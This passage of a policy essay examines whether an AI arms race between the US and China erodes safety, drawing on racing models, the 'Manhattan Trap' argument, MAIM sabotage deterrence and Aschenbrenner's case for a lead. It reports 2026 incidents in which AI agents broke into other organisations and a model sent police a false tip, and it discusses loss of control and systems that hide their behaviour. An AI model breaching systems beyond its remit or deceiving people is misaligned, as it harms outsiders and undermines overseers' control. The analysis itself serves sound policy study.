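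The companies' behaviour in 2026 fits that objection. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Both companies slowed down while the government's declared aim was to win, and their own incidents seem to have influenced them more than any government strategy did.

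But commercial competition had already weakened one promise to pause. Anthropic had pledged to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under a policy it adopted in February 2026, it would stop only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

Documents matter more inside government because officials have to follow them. Lawfare reports that Hegseth has said of military AI that "speed wins", and he can order the Pentagon to field new models within 30 days. An officer who wants another month of testing then has to justify the delay.

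### How hurry reduces care

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI. It has five parts:

- **Capability (c).** Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and μ. When μ is large, skill matters more than risk-taking.
- **Safety (s).** Each team chooses a level from 0, no precautions, to 1, total safety.
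- **The winner.** The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down.
- **The result.** The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- **Enmity (e).** A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after any disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two countries have μ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows how capable either side is. If both take full precautions, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. If one cuts its safety level to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to about 60 per cent and its expected payoff to 0.54. The other country has the same incentive to cut safety.

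Each country can gain by cutting safety until both reach s = μ/(n × e), where n is the number of teams. Here s is 0.5. At that level the chance of disaster is 50%, and each country's expected payoff has fallen to 0.25. Both would have done better if both had stayed careful, but neither can gain by changing its safety level alone.

The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived give these chances of disaster for two teams:

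| What the teams know | e = 1, μ = 1 | e = 0.5, μ = 1 | e = 1, μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability only | 67% | 56% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% | 42% |

Enmity is the number that official writing could most plausibly change. In the first row, halving enmity removes the danger. An official who reads for years that losing to China would be a catastrophe may come to have an enmity (e) close to 1.

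The table also shows that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. This conflicts with governments' natural response to a race, which is to spy on the other side.

The model assumes that the first team to finish wins everything, that precautions always cost speed, and that teams cannot drop out or make agreements. Because it also assumes that less care means more danger and that a disaster is equally bad for everyone, it cannot be evidence for the last two steps of the critics' argument. It does show how teams that dread a disaster could still end up causing one.

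The assumption that speed comes at the expense of control is weaker for faults that users notice. Customers avoid unreliable products, militaries do not want drones that disobey orders, and a developer that learns to steer its models well may build better ones. But a hurried team would probably still drop its precautions against a system that hides its behaviour.

Less care might also make little difference to control, because a hurried team will succeed if controlling a very capable system is easy, and even a careful team will fail if it is impossible. Hurry matters if the difficulty is somewhere in between. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would leave less time for alignment research, draw money and people away from it, and make it harder for the United States and China to work on it together.

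The incidents of 2026 don't settle this. Anthropic's models breached other organisations during misconfigured tests. Rushing can lead to misconfiguration, but engineers with plenty of time also make that mistake, so linking the breaches to haste would require evidence about how the company prepared those tests.

### When the winner loses too

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that racing to build superintelligence is a mistake even under the assumptions of people who favor it. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this.

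If a system could defeat the armed forces of a superpower, losing control of it would threaten the country that built it. To be decisive, the advantage would also have to arrive suddenly, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. Sudden progress would leave engineers little time to develop new methods of control, and methods that worked on weaker systems might fail. A race is therefore more dangerous when the advantage at stake is more decisive. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is overall.

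They compare the choice to a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. In their illustration, two states that both hold back get 10 each, and two that both race get 1 each. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table matches their explanation only if the second player's payoff is listed first.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

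Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a rational government would race. Suppose the United States thinks that if it builds a superintelligence, there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, which would threaten human survival. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as a loss of control. It will therefore build, because building carries the smaller risk.

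The result of the example depends on that last judgement. If American officials thought Chinese dominance would be a third as bad as a loss of control, and a Chinese project as likely as their own to go wrong, the expected harm from holding back would be 8 per cent of a catastrophe, and they would do better to wait. The numbers are invented, but they show how much can depend on how officials describe a rival's victory.

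Katzke and Futerman's argument is against racing to superintelligence, not against the competition frame as a whole. They say that a country can pursue a general lead in technology without joining such a race. The USCC's proposal for a crash programme to acquire AGI is close to what they criticise. The 2021 commission's aim of staying two generations ahead in chips is not, unless officials treat the chips as a step towards superintelligence.

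Sceptics can also question the idea of superintelligence, the prize in this competition. The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define superintelligence if nobody can yet conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues reply that something hard to conceive of need not be improbable, and give the example of viruses before modern medicine.

Smaller losses of control may not do much harm to the developer that wins the race. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into another company, and an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. If most of the damage from a runaway system falls on outsiders, the developer has less reason to slow down. This weakens the claim that racing is self-defeating but strengthens the case for regulation.

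### Sabotage as a safeguard

*Superintelligence Strategy*, co-written by Eric Schmidt, the 2021 commission's former chairman, is the fullest attempt to fit loss of control into security thinking. It says rivalry could lead officials to tolerate a "double-digit risk of losing control". For comparison, it cites the physicist Arthur Compton, who set the acceptable risk at three in a million when Manhattan Project scientists feared that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere.

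*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects three existing strategies. It argues that removing all restrictions would let terrorists obtain dangerous systems. A voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it, and nobody could check that the others had stopped. An American crash programme of the kind the USCC proposed would be visible from space and invite attack.

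As an alternative, "Superintelligence Strategy" proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which is modelled on nuclear deterrence. Under MAIM, any country that bids for AI dominance should expect rivals to sabotage its project, because it could dominate them if it kept control of the AI and would endanger everyone if it lost control. The sabotage could start with spying and secret tampering with training, then escalate to open cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, missile strikes on data centres.

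Schmidt and his co-authors give intelligence agencies a reason to watch for loss of control abroad, because a reckless AI project has a government behind it even though a runaway system does not.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that the threat would work. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless, and note that experts disagree about whether cyber attacks would be enough. Sabotage might also make matters worse, because an attacker that secretly corrupted a model's training could leave its rival with a system that behaves unexpectedly.

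The proposal also conflicts with another part of the paper. Schmidt and his co-authors warn that armed forces could lose control gradually, through many sensible decisions to rely on AI, because a force without it would be outmatched. Yet they recommend adopting AI weapons and "carefully integrating AI into command and control" to stay competitive. Careful integration might prevent this loss of control, but by their own account competition would keep pushing armed forces to rely more on AI.

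### Can a lead pay for safety?

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that racing can reduce the risk of losing control of AI. He argued that a healthy lead "gives us room to maneuver", because the United States could give up part of it to spend longer on alignment. It could then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

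The 2013 model partly supports him. When both teams know each other's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking. When enmity is 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 with a lead of 0.2 and 0.6 with a lead of 0.6.

But enmity matters as much as the lead. A lead of 0.3 with enmity (e) of 0.5 gives a safety level of 0.6, whereas a lead of 0.4 with e = 1 gives only 0.4. A strategy that lengthened the lead by a third but doubled enmity would make the winner less careful. Whether the competition frame helps or harms therefore depends partly on whether it changes the lead or enmity more, which nobody has measured.

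Katzke and Futerman instead object that a rival that saw itself falling far behind would have good reason to attack the leader's project or steal from it. It would hold off only if it thought it could still win, and then the race would be too close to leave time for safety work.

For a lead to help, the government would also have to use it to slow down. In the public texts of NSM-25 and NSPM-11, neither Biden nor Trump set a point at which it would do so. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would choose to slow down, since it has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned.

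The strongest reply to critics of the race is that a country that slows down alone could fall behind its rivals. Vance has warned that if America paused, it could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", and Kupor made a milder version of the point after the 2026 incidents. The worry extends beyond China, since a 2020 survey found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, and some of the people running them dismissed safety concerns.

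In the model, one country acting alone might achieve little. In the first example, both countries had settled at a safety level of 0.5. If one moved to full precautions and the other did not respond, the careful country would win only one time in eight, and the chance of disaster would fall from 50 per cent to about 44 per cent.

The result changes if the rival can see the careful country's precautions and trusts that they will last. Armstrong and colleagues did not work out this case, but their rules imply an answer. The rival needs to cut fewer corners, so its best safety level rises to about 0.82. The chance of disaster falls to about 12 per cent, and even the careful country's expected result improves, from 0.25 to 0.33. Information about a rival's precautions therefore makes the race safer, unlike information about its capability, which makes the race more dangerous.

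So the reply is right about a quiet slowdown but much weaker for one that others can verify. Katzke and Futerman think verification is feasible because a superintelligence project would need large, conspicuous facilities and would look different from civilian AI. Rendall and colleagues are less confident about the long run, when better algorithms may let people build such systems on ordinary hardware.

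### What security agencies would bring

Schmidt and his co-authors argue that national security is the best framework for managing AI because governments already have experience with dangerous technology. They would use export licences to track advanced chips, tamper-evident cameras to monitor data centres, and counter-espionage to prevent the theft of models. If a spy service stole a model and ran it without its safeguards, the original developer's precautions would do little to prevent harm.

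Security agencies also have skills and powers that civilian bodies lack. The National Security Agency, which helped test OpenAI's o1, has classified information about cyber attacks. America's civilian testers have depended on companies' consent, but an agency with legal authority over a project could require a test or stop the work.

Secrecy is the most doubtful of these advantages. It protects a model from theft but also hides failures from outside researchers who might recognise them. Rendall and colleagues add that it makes public debate about the risks harder, and Katzke and Futerman think extreme security could drive away the best engineers.

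Bringing in security agencies could also make the rivalry worse. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that Washington's zero-sum view of AI already raises the risk of conflict with China, possibly over Taiwan. Treating loss of control as a security threat could add to that risk, because officials would ask whose AI it was. Under MAIM, a Chinese laboratory that admitted losing control of a model would give the United States a reason to attack it, so it would have good grounds to keep quiet, as would an American laboratory in the same position. The channel for AI incidents that the two governments announced in September 2026 can work only if a country can report an accident without inviting retaliation.

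Contributors to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) disagreed about whether the main danger is the race itself or the uncertain period before anyone has AGI. Rivals can cooperate on security while they compete, as when the United States shared nuclear lock technology with the Soviet Union.

Rendall and colleagues propose something similar for AI. They think joint safety research could succeed even if limits on development fail, because whichever country finished first would know more about controlling its system. An obstacle to their proposal is the 2021 commissioners' worry that safety methods could also improve a rival's weapons.
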